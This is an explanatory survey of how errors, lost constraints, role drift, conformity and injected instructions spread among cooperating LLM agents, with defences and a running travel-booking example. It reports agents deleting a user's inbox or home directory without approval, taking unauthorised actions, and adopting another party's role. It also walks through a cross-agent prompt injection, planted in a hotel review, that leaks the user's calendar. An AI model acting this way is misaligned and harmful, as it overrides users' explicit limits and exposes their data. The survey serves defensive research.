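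Software then split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning worse claims. The score is based on both a comparison against a list of verified facts and a language model's judgement. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

Part of this improvement came from agents saying less. Jamshidi and colleagues tracked claims from one answer to the next and found that agents corrected 35.2% and weakened another 19.4%, while 21.3% stayed wrong and 7.3% got worse. Agents also deleted 11.4% and "overcorrected" 3.8%, meaning they damaged or dropped something true. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents. For example, if an agent deleted a doubtful arrival time, the hallucination score would improve, but the hotel agent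 would have no arrival time to use.

GPT-5.3's average score across the experiment matches the average for first agents to six decimal places, and Llama's matches the average for third agents. This implies that every main run used the same order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third. The improvement by the third step may therefore simply reflect that Llama writes answers that score well. A separate test of all six orders helps distinguish the effect of position from the effect of the model. The final score ranged from 0.263 with Llama last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first and 0.33 when it wrote last, so it probably did benefit from the other models' drafts, but by closer to 0.09 than 0.15.

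A single agent was more factually accurate than the chain, with or without retrieved documents. The agent that worked from documents had an accuracy of 0.815, the highest of the methods compared, though its hallucination score of 0.352 was worse than the chain's. The agent without documents reached an accuracy of 0.792, compared with 0.769 for the chain. A user who needs the right landing time may do better with one agent that has the airline's page open than with three agents revising a summary of it.

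These agents had no documents, so their corrections had to come from what the models had learned in training. That works for photosynthesis, which appears many times in every large model's training data, but not for the landing time of a particular flight in May 2027, which no model has learned.

### A chain that hid errors

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies agents that pass on facts they can't know from training. Its four-agent chain writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Only the researcher sees the filings. All four agents run on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

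As soon as the researcher finished, software altered 346 figures across 140 questions, shifting amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then looked for the altered figures at every stage. GPT-4o had to spot suspicious claims without seeing the filings, while a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Text examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the number-matching program |
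| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's prose | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% |

By the end, neither detector could find 23.7% of the errors, although at least one had been able to find each of these at an earlier stage. Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with a false figure of $71.2 billion for Boeing's costs. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from it, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer approves the report, which is internally consistent. In the Lisbon trip, "lands at 20:40" could become "will reach the hotel by 22:00" and then "standard check-in is fine". Anyone can check the first statement against the airline's page, but not the last, because it no longer gives a time.

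A better model catches more errors, but not all of them. When Singh and Pawar had other models check the researcher's figures, where errors are easiest to find, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Altered percentages were easier to catch than altered dollar amounts, because a shift of several points often looks absurd while a cost that is 15% too high does not. Similarly, a capable calendar agent could catch an incorrect arrival time of 12:40 because it clashes with the user's meeting, which ends at 14:00. The agent would need the airline's page to catch an incorrect arrival time of 20:40, which doesn't clash with anything.

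Despite the title, the number of wrong figures went down along the chain. In a second version of the pipeline, run on Gemini 2.5 Flash without checks, 60.7% of the altered figures were still in the final report. Most of the loss happened at the writer step. The altered figures were present in 92.2% of cases after the analyst and 65.9% after the writer, probably because a short report leaves out many numbers. But a conclusion based on an omitted figure can stay in the report, and a program that searches for the figure would miss that conclusion.

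### How an error spreads through a group

In a chain, each agent gets an error from the agent before it, while peers can get the same error from several agents. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this with a formula similar to the correction formula above. In the model, agents get errors only from agents whose messages they read. An error passes from one agent to one reader in a round with probability *β*, and an affected agent recovers with probability *δ*. If *k* of the agents that a reader reads have the error, the reader adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − *β*)ᵏ.

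For groups in which everyone reads everyone, a *β* of 0.37 fit the data best. At that value, the hotel agent would have a 37% chance of adopting 20:40 if only the flight agent repeated it, and a 60% chance if the calendar agent repeated it too. The model counts these as two separate exposures, even though the calendar agent's only source for the time is the flight agent.

Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for an error to grow while few agents hold it:

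*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*

Here *A* is the table of who reads whom, and *ρ*(*A*), its *spectral radius*, measures how strongly the connections multiply whatever passes through them. For *n* peers that all read each other, it is *n* − 1. For a hub that exchanges messages with *n* − 1 other agents, it is the square root of *n* − 1. The spectral radius is 9 for ten peers, but only 3 for a hub and nine other agents. The condition doesn't work for a one-way chain. The chain's spectral radius is zero, so the condition predicts that an error won't grow, but in the fitted chain the error ended up in 92% of the agents.

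The fitted recovery rates were very low, between zero and 0.025, but the "error" in those runs was a meaningless random codeword. The researchers planted it in groups of five agents and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. An agent has no reason to correct a codeword, so these runs measure how readily agents copy text and give little evidence of how often they would fix a wrong arrival time.

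A second experiment used something closer to a factual error. Xie and colleagues added an outdated notice about a change of data source to one agent's standing instructions, then ran groups of three or four agents in six popular frameworks. In five of the frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89.2% did. Including a reviewer agent didn't reliably stop the notice from spreading. These rates are probably near the upper limit for an ordinary mistake, because agents have good reason to trust their standing instructions.

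How far a notice spread depended heavily on where it was planted. In CrewAI and LangGraph, the two frameworks built around a central agent, a notice planted in that agent reached every agent, while one planted in an outlying agent reached only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A central agent can therefore filter out a worker's mistake. Peers have no official centre, but one can form when several agents depend on the same agent's output. In the Lisbon trip, the hotel and calendar agents both depend on the flight agent's times, so an error in those times is more dangerous than one in the hotel's cancellation policy.

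Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to remove over time, as later work builds on them, but their evidence is thin. When they intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6, they found an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated text, respectively. That count would rise with any delay, whether or not the agents resisted correction. Pressure to agree with the group could add to the problem, but an error can spread this way without it, as long as agents reuse each other's text.

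### What the 17.2-fold figure measures

The widely quoted claim that groups of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The paper is the broadest comparison of agent arrangements among these studies, testing 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six sets of tasks covered web research, financial analysis, office work, software repair, command-line work and crafting objects in Minecraft.

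| Arrangement | How output travels | Messages per turn | Error amplification | Success rate | Failures relative to one agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | It doesn't | 0 | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | A program joins separate answers | 0 | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | Peers debate with each other | 0.41 | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator plus some peer messages | 0.24 | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
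| Centralized | Everything passes through an orchestrator | 0.39 | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

In the independent arrangement, three agents work without exchanging messages, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. The figure of 17.2 therefore does not measure how errors spread between peers. When peers do message each other, the figure is 7.8.

Kim and colleagues estimated the amplification figures from the text that the agents produced while working, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. A figure of 17.2 therefore doesn't mean that there were 17 times as many wrong answers. They also divide a group's failure rate by a single agent's, and put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column of the table gives the same ratio, calculated from the average success rates. Only the independent agents fall in that range, and the debating peers failed very slightly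 less often than a single agent. In the statistical analysis, the amplification figure had no significant effect on success after accounting for the other measures of coordination (*p* = 0.66).

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) repeats the 17.2 and the 4.4 alongside a theorem that helps to show they can't be ratios of a whole job's chance of failure to a single part's. Suppose *n* agents each do a separate part of a job, each part goes wrong with probability *p*, and any surviving error spoils the whole job. If the errors are independent, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is never more than *n* times *p*. For three agents and a *p* of 0.05, the job is 2.85 times as likely to fail as a single part. Kim and colleagues' independent groups had three agents, so their ratio could not have exceeded 3.

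Their counts of factual errors are more useful, and suggest that communication helps. When an orchestrator or other peers checked the work, agents made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. Independent agents made 4.6% more. Peers left out needed context in 11.2% of cases, against 15.8 to 25.2% for the baseline, and also made fewer numerical errors. Misunderstandings between agents caused a new kind of failure, but only in 3.2% of cases.

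The Lisbon agents divide the job, so only one of them reads each page, whereas the debating agents all worked on the same question with the same tools and had three rounds to challenge each other. The Minecraft tasks may be a better guide to work in which each step depends on the one before, as the room depends on the flight. Every group did worse on those tasks than a single agent, which succeeded on 56.8% of them, compared with 33.2% for debating peers.

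### Checks between one agent and the next

Two of the studies tested ways to catch errors as they pass between agents. Singh and Pawar put a checkpoint after each agent in the Gemini version of their pipeline. A program compared the figures with reference values and attached corrections to the text before the next agent read it. The checkpoints reduced the share of altered figures that remained in the final report to 16.2%, from 60.7% without them. When the same program ran only at the end, 58.4% remained. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

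That comparison is uneven because the final check could flag errors but not get them fixed. Sending flagged reports back to the writer might have removed many more errors, but the experiment didn't test this. The detection rates at the three checkpoints (75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7%) also overstate how quickly errors become hard to detect. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, each rate seems to be a share of all 346 altered figures, including those already removed at an earlier checkpoint. Only 24.6% of the altered figures were still in the writer's text when the last checkpoint ran. If that reading is right, that checkpoint caught about 43% of the errors that remained.

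Even so, early checks seem more useful than later ones. The first checkpoint caught nearly as many errors as all three together, which caught 76.9%, and in the earlier experiment the number-matching program also did best on the researcher's raw figures. Singh and Pawar also multiply the three miss rates to predict that 10.6% of errors should get past every checkpoint. The actual figure was 16.2%, about one and a half times the prediction. They attribute the gap to numbers that agents had reformatted or rounded, such as "$71.2 billion" and "71.2B". An error in a form that one checkpoint can't match may well get past the next one, so the checkpoints' misses are not independent either.

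With the checkpoints, reports scored 3.93 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.44 when the program ran only at the end. Only one of the 266 interventions was a false alarm, so false alarms don't explain the difference. In 87 of them, the next agent removed the wrong figure but didn't put in the right one. The hotel agent, for example, would discard 20:40 but still not have the guest's correct landing time.

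Xie and colleagues built a more general checking layer that sits between the agents and reads every message. It works on individual claims, which it handles in this order:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims, such as "the guest lands at 20:40" and "the budget is 590 euros".
2. A small model compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. Those that follow from the record go through.
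3. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer holds back the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The number of retries has a limit, after which the layer removes the claim.
4. A claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts counts as uncertain. Depending on the setting, the layer passes it on with a warning or first checks it against outside evidence.

If the record already contained 21:40 from the airline's page, the layer would stop 20:40 and send it back. If the record had no landing time, the fastest setting would let 20:40 through, labeled as unconfirmed.

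The main result is a rise from 32% to 89% in the share of final products that didn't contain the planted falsehood. The 32% is for agents that review their own messages before sending them. With no defence, the share was about 2%. These runs were harsher than everyday use, since many of the planted claims were presented as company policy or urgent security warnings.

The 0.89 success rate comes from the fastest setting, which skips outside checks. That setting used about 21,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each safe result, against 13,000 for self-review. Checking every uncertain claim raised success to 0.94 but used 58,000 tokens. Two rival defences kept the falsehood out in 0.79 and 0.76 of runs, but mostly by making the task fail, and they produced a safe and usable result in only 0.11 and 0.16. The layer was weakest on LangGraph, where success under the security-warning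 attack was 76.7% on every setting.

Blocking mattered more than detection on its own. When the layer screened claims but didn't block them or send them back, success fell to 3.1%, close to the result with no defence. Without the split into single claims, success was 40.0%. Adding "this may be wrong" to a message therefore can't be expected to give much protection if the agent still sends it.

### Why the results differ

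The studies differ mainly in the value of *c* they imply for the second formula. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents corrected roughly 35% of claims at each handoff, which would hold the error at about 12% if *p* were 0.05. With the same *p*, the highest recovery rate in Xie and colleagues' codeword runs, 0.025, would let the error reach 67%. These estimates are rough, because neither study measured *p* and the correction and recovery rates describe different things.

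The four studies also count errors differently. Suppose the hotel agent reads the wrong time, 20:40, and writes only "no late check-in needed". Jamshidi and colleagues would record a deleted claim, which tends to improve the score. Singh and Pawar's program would search for the wrong number and not find it. Xie and colleagues would in principle count the error as adopted, because their definition includes conclusions that depend on a false premise. Kim and colleagues' amplification figure would change only if the agents did more work as a result. The studies could all measure correctly and still reach different conclusions about whether this message made things better or worse.

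Access to the source is probably the main reason for the gap. Agents did well when they could draw on general knowledge or use the same tools as their peers, and badly when they had only the previous agent's text. Tab agents fall in between, because the hotel agent could open the airline's page if it had the address and permission.

The effect of sharing a model is harder to determine. Singh and Pawar ran all their agents on one model, while Jamshidi and colleagues used three, which fits the idea that different models catch each other's mistakes. When Jamshidi and colleagues had one model revise its own answer, the hallucination score was 0.371, compared with 0.272 for the mixed chain, though Llama's position at the end of the chain explains some of that difference. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. On average, the teams that debated scored 2 percentage points higher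 than teams made up only of the stronger model, and those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower. None of these comparisons isolates how often two agents make the same mistake for the same reason.

Three tab agents from one vendor would most likely share a model, so the hotel agent might repeat the flight agent's subtraction even if it read the airline's page itself. The flight agent could lower that risk by quoting the page, "arrives 21:40 (local time)", next to its own conclusion. A simple program could then detect that the two times differ, without using a language model.

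## How agents in conversation lose track of the task

A program that compares two landing times can catch a wrong number, but an exchange can also fail when every number is right. Suppose the user in the Lisbon example asked for refundable fares only, because the conference might move online. The flight agent reports a 310-euro flight that lands at 21:40 on the Tuesday, and the price, date and time all match the airline's page. But the fare isn't refundable, and by now no agent has the words "refundable fares only" in its context.

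This is *drift*, in which the exchange moves away from the user's task, its constraints or the agents' original roles. Checking statements against web pages won't reveal drift, because the exchange has to be checked against the user's request. Drift can happen even when no single agent breaks its own rules, as the overspent Lisbon budget showed. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) reports the same problem in a travel assistant. Frontier models that were given the assistant's components as tools, along with the budget rule, still released plans over the limit in 15 to 30% of cases, though most of these plans were only slightly over.

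Researchers have measured three ways that agents in conversation lose track of the task: summaries omit constraints, agents slip into their partner's role, and agents abandon correct answers to agree with the group.

### Constraints that fade in summaries

Agents can lose a requirement even when each message is a defensible summary of the one before it. The user writes "refundable fares only". After dozens of page snapshots, the flight agent's software compresses its context and summarizes this as "user prefers a flexible fare". The flight agent then asks a second agent, on another airline's site, for something "flexible if possible". The second agent treats flexibility as a tie-breaker between equally cheap fares. It finds no tie, so it reports the airline's cheapest fare without mentioning refunds.

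*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports early experiments on such chains, in which a model reworked the previous step's output at each of 50 steps. Different starting texts tended to converge on similar properties, more strongly when the instructions were open-ended than when they were constrained. The experiments measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, so they provide little evidence about whether a booking condition would survive.

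*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested that more directly. Each chain of six agents started with a brief of twelve facts, including deadlines and prohibitions, and each agent in turn had to restate the whole brief. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts to the end in every format tested, while a small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82%. The strong model did best with ordinary prose and an added instruction to convey every fact and copy numbers, names and codes exactly. It then lost no facts and used about a quarter fewer tokens than with JSON, a structured data format.

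A capable model can therefore copy "refundable fares only" six times accurately. The losses begin when it has to shorten the text. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which some facts came with restrictions on their use, such as an appointment that one colleague must not hear about. They scored how well facts and restrictions survived a handoff, from 0 (all lost) to 1 (all intact). In GPT-5-mini's ordinary handoffs, facts scored 0.994 and restrictions 0.954. With a limit of 25 words, facts scored 0.997 and restrictions fell to 0.690. Under the same limit, a flagship model scored lower on both, with 0.983 for facts and 0.526 for restrictions.

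The wording of a restriction strongly affected whether the next agent followed it. When the handoff included only "use discretion", GPT-5-mini disclosed the protected fact in 35 of 48 cases. This fell to 6 with "please consider not disclosing" and to 2 with a plain statement that the fact was confidential. These were privacy rules, but an agent booking fares would probably also follow "refundable only" more reliably than "flexibility would be good", because the first states a definite requirement.

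A single agent can lose a constraint in the same way when its software compresses its context. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described telling an agent to confirm before acting and then watching it delete her inbox. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a similar instruction, in which an agent had to suggest emails for deletion but not act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compressed. After compression, when a message prompted it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. In the study's larger tests, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. Summaries of shorter histories kept far more, up to about 90% when the context was a tenth as long.

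Agents can also stop treating a constraint as binding even though it remains in the text. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer notes that a document needs security approval before anyone shares it. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway. A search for the word "approval" would miss this failure because the word appears at every stage.

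Sun and colleagues tried several kinds of handoff. Compression through several stages weakened or removed the requirement in 97.2% of cases, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. Handoffs that left the approval for someone to sort out later weakened the requirement less often, in 76.7% of cases, but led to a forbidden action in 60.8%. An agent that reads "someone will check the refund terms" may be more likely to book than one that reads nothing about refunds. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers chose conditions that put pressure on the requirement, they simulated all the stages of compression in a single model response, and under the last agent's instructions a caveat alone was no reason to stop.

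Information can also be lost when a worker reports back to an orchestrator. In *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), a study of compliance with a bank's policy manual, the coordinating agent saw only its subagents' written reports. According to the summary in *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the share of policy-relevant facts that went missing rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% with an orchestrator and subagents. A hotel agent would make the same kind of omission if it reported "booked, 574 euros" but left out "no cancellation".

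### Restating the request and returning to the source

Repeating the constraint reduces unapproved actions but doesn't eliminate them. In the inbox experiment, restating it in the first message after compression cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. That is still a lot in 100 sessions for an action the user had explicitly forbidden. The agent was still working from a summary that could describe the job as deleting emails.

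Keeping the user's constraints in a separate list worked better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy out any constraints, and attach the list to every later summary. The list captured over 90% of constraints, and agents chose the compliant option on 93 to 96% of two-option test questions, up from about 54% with the summary alone. For the Lisbon trip, software could keep "refundable fares only" and "at most 900 euros" in such a list and add it to each agent's context, so that no agent has to pass it on.

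The text that an agent's actions are checked against also matters. In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and presents 600 office tasks built around the same problem. In each task, some actions require the user's approval, but the agents have the tools to take them without it. For example, agents may prepare a payment but need approval to issue it. The tasks involve no attacks on the system or planted false information.

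| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | about 85% | 0.4% |
| Peers | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Supervisors directing workers | 97.1% | 11.7% |

Peers do well at keeping track of the task, which is encouraging for tab agents that message each other directly. Xu and colleagues attribute this to peers acting directly on the user's request, while a worker under a supervisor acts on a restatement. More than seven in ten losses happened at the first handoff, even in trees with three levels of supervisors. Anyone who can inspect only one message should probably inspect that one.

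Strong models also lost the constraint. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran every agent, the constraint was weakened or lost in 44.7% of runs, but the agents took unauthorised actions in only 1.0% of tasks. That rate was about 9% when the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano ran every agent, and 24.9% when Sol supervised Nano workers. The mixed team did worse than either model alone because Sol dropped the constraint and Nano was less likely to stop without it.

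Xu and colleagues compared two defences. The first derived a policy from the original request, kept it outside the agents' conversation, and checked every tool call against it. This reduced unauthorised actions for every model tested and blocked at most 3.5% of the calls the task needed. The second passed the policy down the chain of agents, each of which could keep or narrow it but not widen it. This stopped all unauthorised actions, but the agents narrowed the policy so much that it blocked up to 54.5% of needed calls and cut task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. Relying on agents to pass the rules along is therefore a poor substitute for checking calls against the user's original request.

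Agents can also lose what they have learned when they hand a task over. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had models play 56 small games with hidden rules. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The last agent in the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four rounds.

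Liu then let each writer see the full record of earlier rounds instead of just the previous note. The notes did not get longer, but this change recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Most of the damage therefore came from summarising summaries. A flight agent updating the hotel agent for the fifth time should write from the original request and the log of events instead of editing its fourth update. This requires someone to keep the log and a model to reread it.

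### When structured fields help

Replacing prose with fields has had mixed results. Telling Liu's note-writers to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open changed little, because a field for confirmed rules doesn't help an agent that hasn't worked out the rules. Zeng's small model lost 20% of the facts when it first converted the brief to JSON, but few after that.

Fields did help when they stated what the next agent could and couldn't do. In the privacy scenarios, a field that listed who could see each fact reduced disclosures to 0 of 48 on two models and 4 of 48 on a third. But the researchers had filled in that field from the correct answers. When they reversed its contents, GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 cases, so a wrong entry can be as bad as none. Sun and colleagues found that adding a label that marked the missing approval as a reason to stop cut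 forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the name of the missing approval left them at 73.4%. For the Lisbon trip, "do not book until refund terms are confirmed" would be a stronger field than "refund terms: unknown".

Chen and colleagues went furthest in this direction. Their orchestrator had to quote each requirement word for word from the request and add a condition that a program could test, such as a maximum price. The program then checked the final decision against these conditions. On runs with the small model Qwen3-8B, some of which included attacks, the program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model doing the same check caught 59.0%. When the researchers supplied a correct list of requirements, the program caught every such decision, so the earlier misses came from how the orchestrator had read the request.

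Without an attacker, signed lists may not be worth the added complexity. On two other models, ordinary JSON handoffs let through fewer bad decisions than signed lists did (2.8% versus 11.1%, and 8.3% versus 16.7%), though the study didn't test whether chance could explain the differences.

### Agents that take on their partner's role

An agent can keep every constraint in its context and still stop working for the user. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents with different goals, mostly customers and sellers. In one setting, hotel booking, the customer agent had a budget and a list of needs, and the hotel agent was supposed to maximise revenue. In one conversation, the customer agent gradually adopted the hotel's language and began proposing packages. The hotel agent did not comment on the change and accepted one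 of the packages.

The researchers call this *echoing*. They suspect that training is to blame, since models mostly learn to answer on behalf of a business and seldom to be its customer. Customer agents did echo more often than sellers, which fits, but the study didn't test the explanation. The rates varied enormously by model:

| Model | Share of conversations with echoing |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the setting |
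| GPT-4o | 58% in car sales, 25% in hotel booking, 17% in supply-chain purchasing |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the setting |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the setting |

The rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also varied by about 43 percentage points between settings. All of these models are at least a year old, so the table is a poor guide to current rates. But the small Llama model did far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shows that general ability isn't what protects an agent. Reasoning reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7% of conversations to 32.8%, and more reasoning effort made no difference.

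Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, so short exchanges are safer. It is also easy to miss, because a conversation with echoing can still end in a deal. About 93% of all the conversations did end in one, and the researchers looked for echoing only among those. In the hotel example, the task's A2A status would be COMPLETED and the confirmation number would be valid, even though the user wouldn't have chosen that room.

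Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests helped somewhat, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed between 64% and 73% whatever the prompt. Periodic reminders of the agents' roles disrupted the conversation. Requiring every agent to fill in a "role" field before its message worked best, reducing echoing to 9%. That figure covers only GPT and Claude models, because the Gemini models couldn't combine the required format with tools. Comparing it with the overall average would exaggerate the benefit, because that average includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest rate.

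In the Lisbon trip, the three agents all work for the same user, so there is less of an opposing side to join. The closest test was a medical consultation between a doctor agent and a patient agent, with no money at stake. Echoing was rarer there, but it still occurred in 15 to 18% of conversations with Gemini 2.5 models and 30% with Llama 3.1 8B. The risk would rise if the booking site had its own sales agent. The user's hotel agent would then be in the same position as the customer agents in the study, and it could start to prefer the deluxe package and pass that preference on to the flight and calendar agents.

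### Agents that give up correct answers to agree

Suppose all three agents have to decide whether a fare is refundable. The calendar agent correctly says no, but the other two say yes and explain why. In the next round, each agent reads the others' answers, and the calendar agent switches to yes. With this *conformity*, an agent gives up a correct answer, whereas in the spread of errors described in the previous section, agents reused a wrong time because they had no other.

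Most of the evidence comes from *multi-agent debate*, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* found that models often changed correct answers to incorrect ones in response to their peers, and that accuracy could fall even when the stronger models were in the majority. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured how often agents switched to the majority's answer, using Qwen3-8B on four sets of questions. When the majority was wrong, agents in the correct minority switched 22.5 to 51.4% of the time. When the majority was right, agents in the mistaken minority switched more often, 65 to 79% of the time.

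A much higher figure circulated in November 2026. VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026), an article sponsored by Cisco's Outshift unit, reports on debates that Outshift staged among teams of five agents. The article names no paper, models or questions, and it presents Outshift's products for the problem. Five agents that all start out wrong will also agree on a wrong answer, so without knowing how hard the questions were, a reader can't tell how much of the 75% is due to conformity.

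Agents that switch to the majority's answer may not have been persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used questions that depend on an intermediate fact, such as which country the Sagrada Família is in, and examined the models' internal activity for traces of that fact. In three of the four models, agents that had switched still represented the fact behind their original answer. Counting votes after discussion can therefore overstate how much the agents agree.

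In the same study, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when it could see its own first answer and 89% of the time when the researchers hid it. This is a single small model, but the result suggests that giving in is linked to the loss of constraints. If software compresses the calendar agent's context between rounds and drops "I read the fare terms and they say no refunds", the agent may have little reason left not to give in.

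The simplest remedy is to collect independent answers before any discussion, and fair evidence suggests that this provides most of the benefit of debate. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues in which a majority vote on the first answers explained much of the gain credited to debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that agents in ten-agent teams running on identical models did better when each revised its own answer in isolation than when they debated without guidance. Changing which agents influence each other can also help. With the method proposed in *Group Perspective Matters*, the rate at which correct minorities gave in fell to between 12.5% and 18.3%, and accuracy on one set of questions rose from 68.8% to 80.8%.

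Debate did reduce factual errors in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, perhaps because their agents had tools, so an agent challenged by a peer could check its answer. Tab agents have tools too, but voting suits them badly because often only one of them has read the relevant page, and two agents that are guessing shouldn't outvote it. It makes more sense for each agent to quote its source before it sees the others' answers, and for an agent without a source to abstain. No study cited here has tested that combination.

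### Models left to talk to each other

The agents in these experiments had a definite task, but Anthropic has also tested agents with almost none. For the system card of Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model in May 2025, researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other, with little instruction beyond permission to discuss anything. Nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness and the models' own existence. By about 30 turns, most had moved on to mutual gratitude and spiritual themes, and some turned into emoji or empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave it a task or role.

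Something similar happened in Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shopkeeper agent, Claudius, got a manager, another agent named Seymour Cash, that was supposed to impose financial discipline. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

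The manager, Cash, also approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on Claude, so the manager probably shared much of the shopkeeper's tendency to accommodate customers. Anthropic attributed more of the shop's improvement to procedures than to the manager. For example, Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. This is one company's account of one shop, without a controlled comparison, but it agrees with the experiments on constraints that a check tied to a specific action helped more than another agent's general instruction to stay on track.

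## How injected instructions pass from one agent to another

Most of the agents in the previous section lost track of the user's request without anyone interfering. An attacker can also replace the request through prompt injection.

In the Lisbon trip, the attacker could be anyone able to post a hotel review on the booking site. Part of the review is an instruction meant for AI agents, and it moves through the group like this:

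1. The hotel agent opens the hotel's page to check the cancellation terms, and the review enters its context with the rest of the page.
2. The hotel agent sends the calendar agent a summary of the booking. Besides the price and dates, the summary contains the attacker's request in the hotel agent's own words.
3. The browser extension delivers the summary and correctly records the hotel agent as the sender.
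4. The calendar agent enters the trip. It also carries out the request and shares the user's whole calendar with an outside address.
5. The calendar site accepts the change, because it came from the user's signed-in account.

*Prismata* (2026) describes an attack much like the first step. An instruction in a product review takes over a shopping agent and makes it leak the user's credit card details. The paper calls this cross-site prompting, after cross-site scripting, an old attack in which a stranger's script runs on an otherwise harmless site. The booking site in the trip example could carry such an instruction just by publishing reviews, even if the site is honest and works correctly.

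Neither agent has the injected instruction's whole path in its context. The hotel agent has the review but doesn't learn what the calendar agent did with the summary, and the calendar agent has a message from a known peer but not the review. Someone who checked only the calendar agent's log would find a request from the hotel agent and a tool call that carried it out, as they would after a normal booking.

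The hotel agent may have faithfully reported the text as information about the hotel without obeying it, in which case the calendar agent was the first to act on the instruction. An attack can also succeed when an agent obeys only part of an instruction. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) cites a benchmark, WASP, in which web agents began to follow injected instructions far more often than they completed the attacker's goal. A single agent that stops halfway usually does little damage, but in a group, the first half of the job may be sending a message, and an agent with different tools can do the rest.

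### Why an agent may trust a peer more than a page

Developers can tell an agent to treat web pages as untrusted, but they can't easily tell it to treat its peers that way, because it gets its work from them. The flight agent is only useful if the hotel agent acts on messages such as "lands at 21:40". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that subagents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently. It adds that the attacker needs no access to the channel between agents, since the compromised agent relays the instruction through its normal interface.

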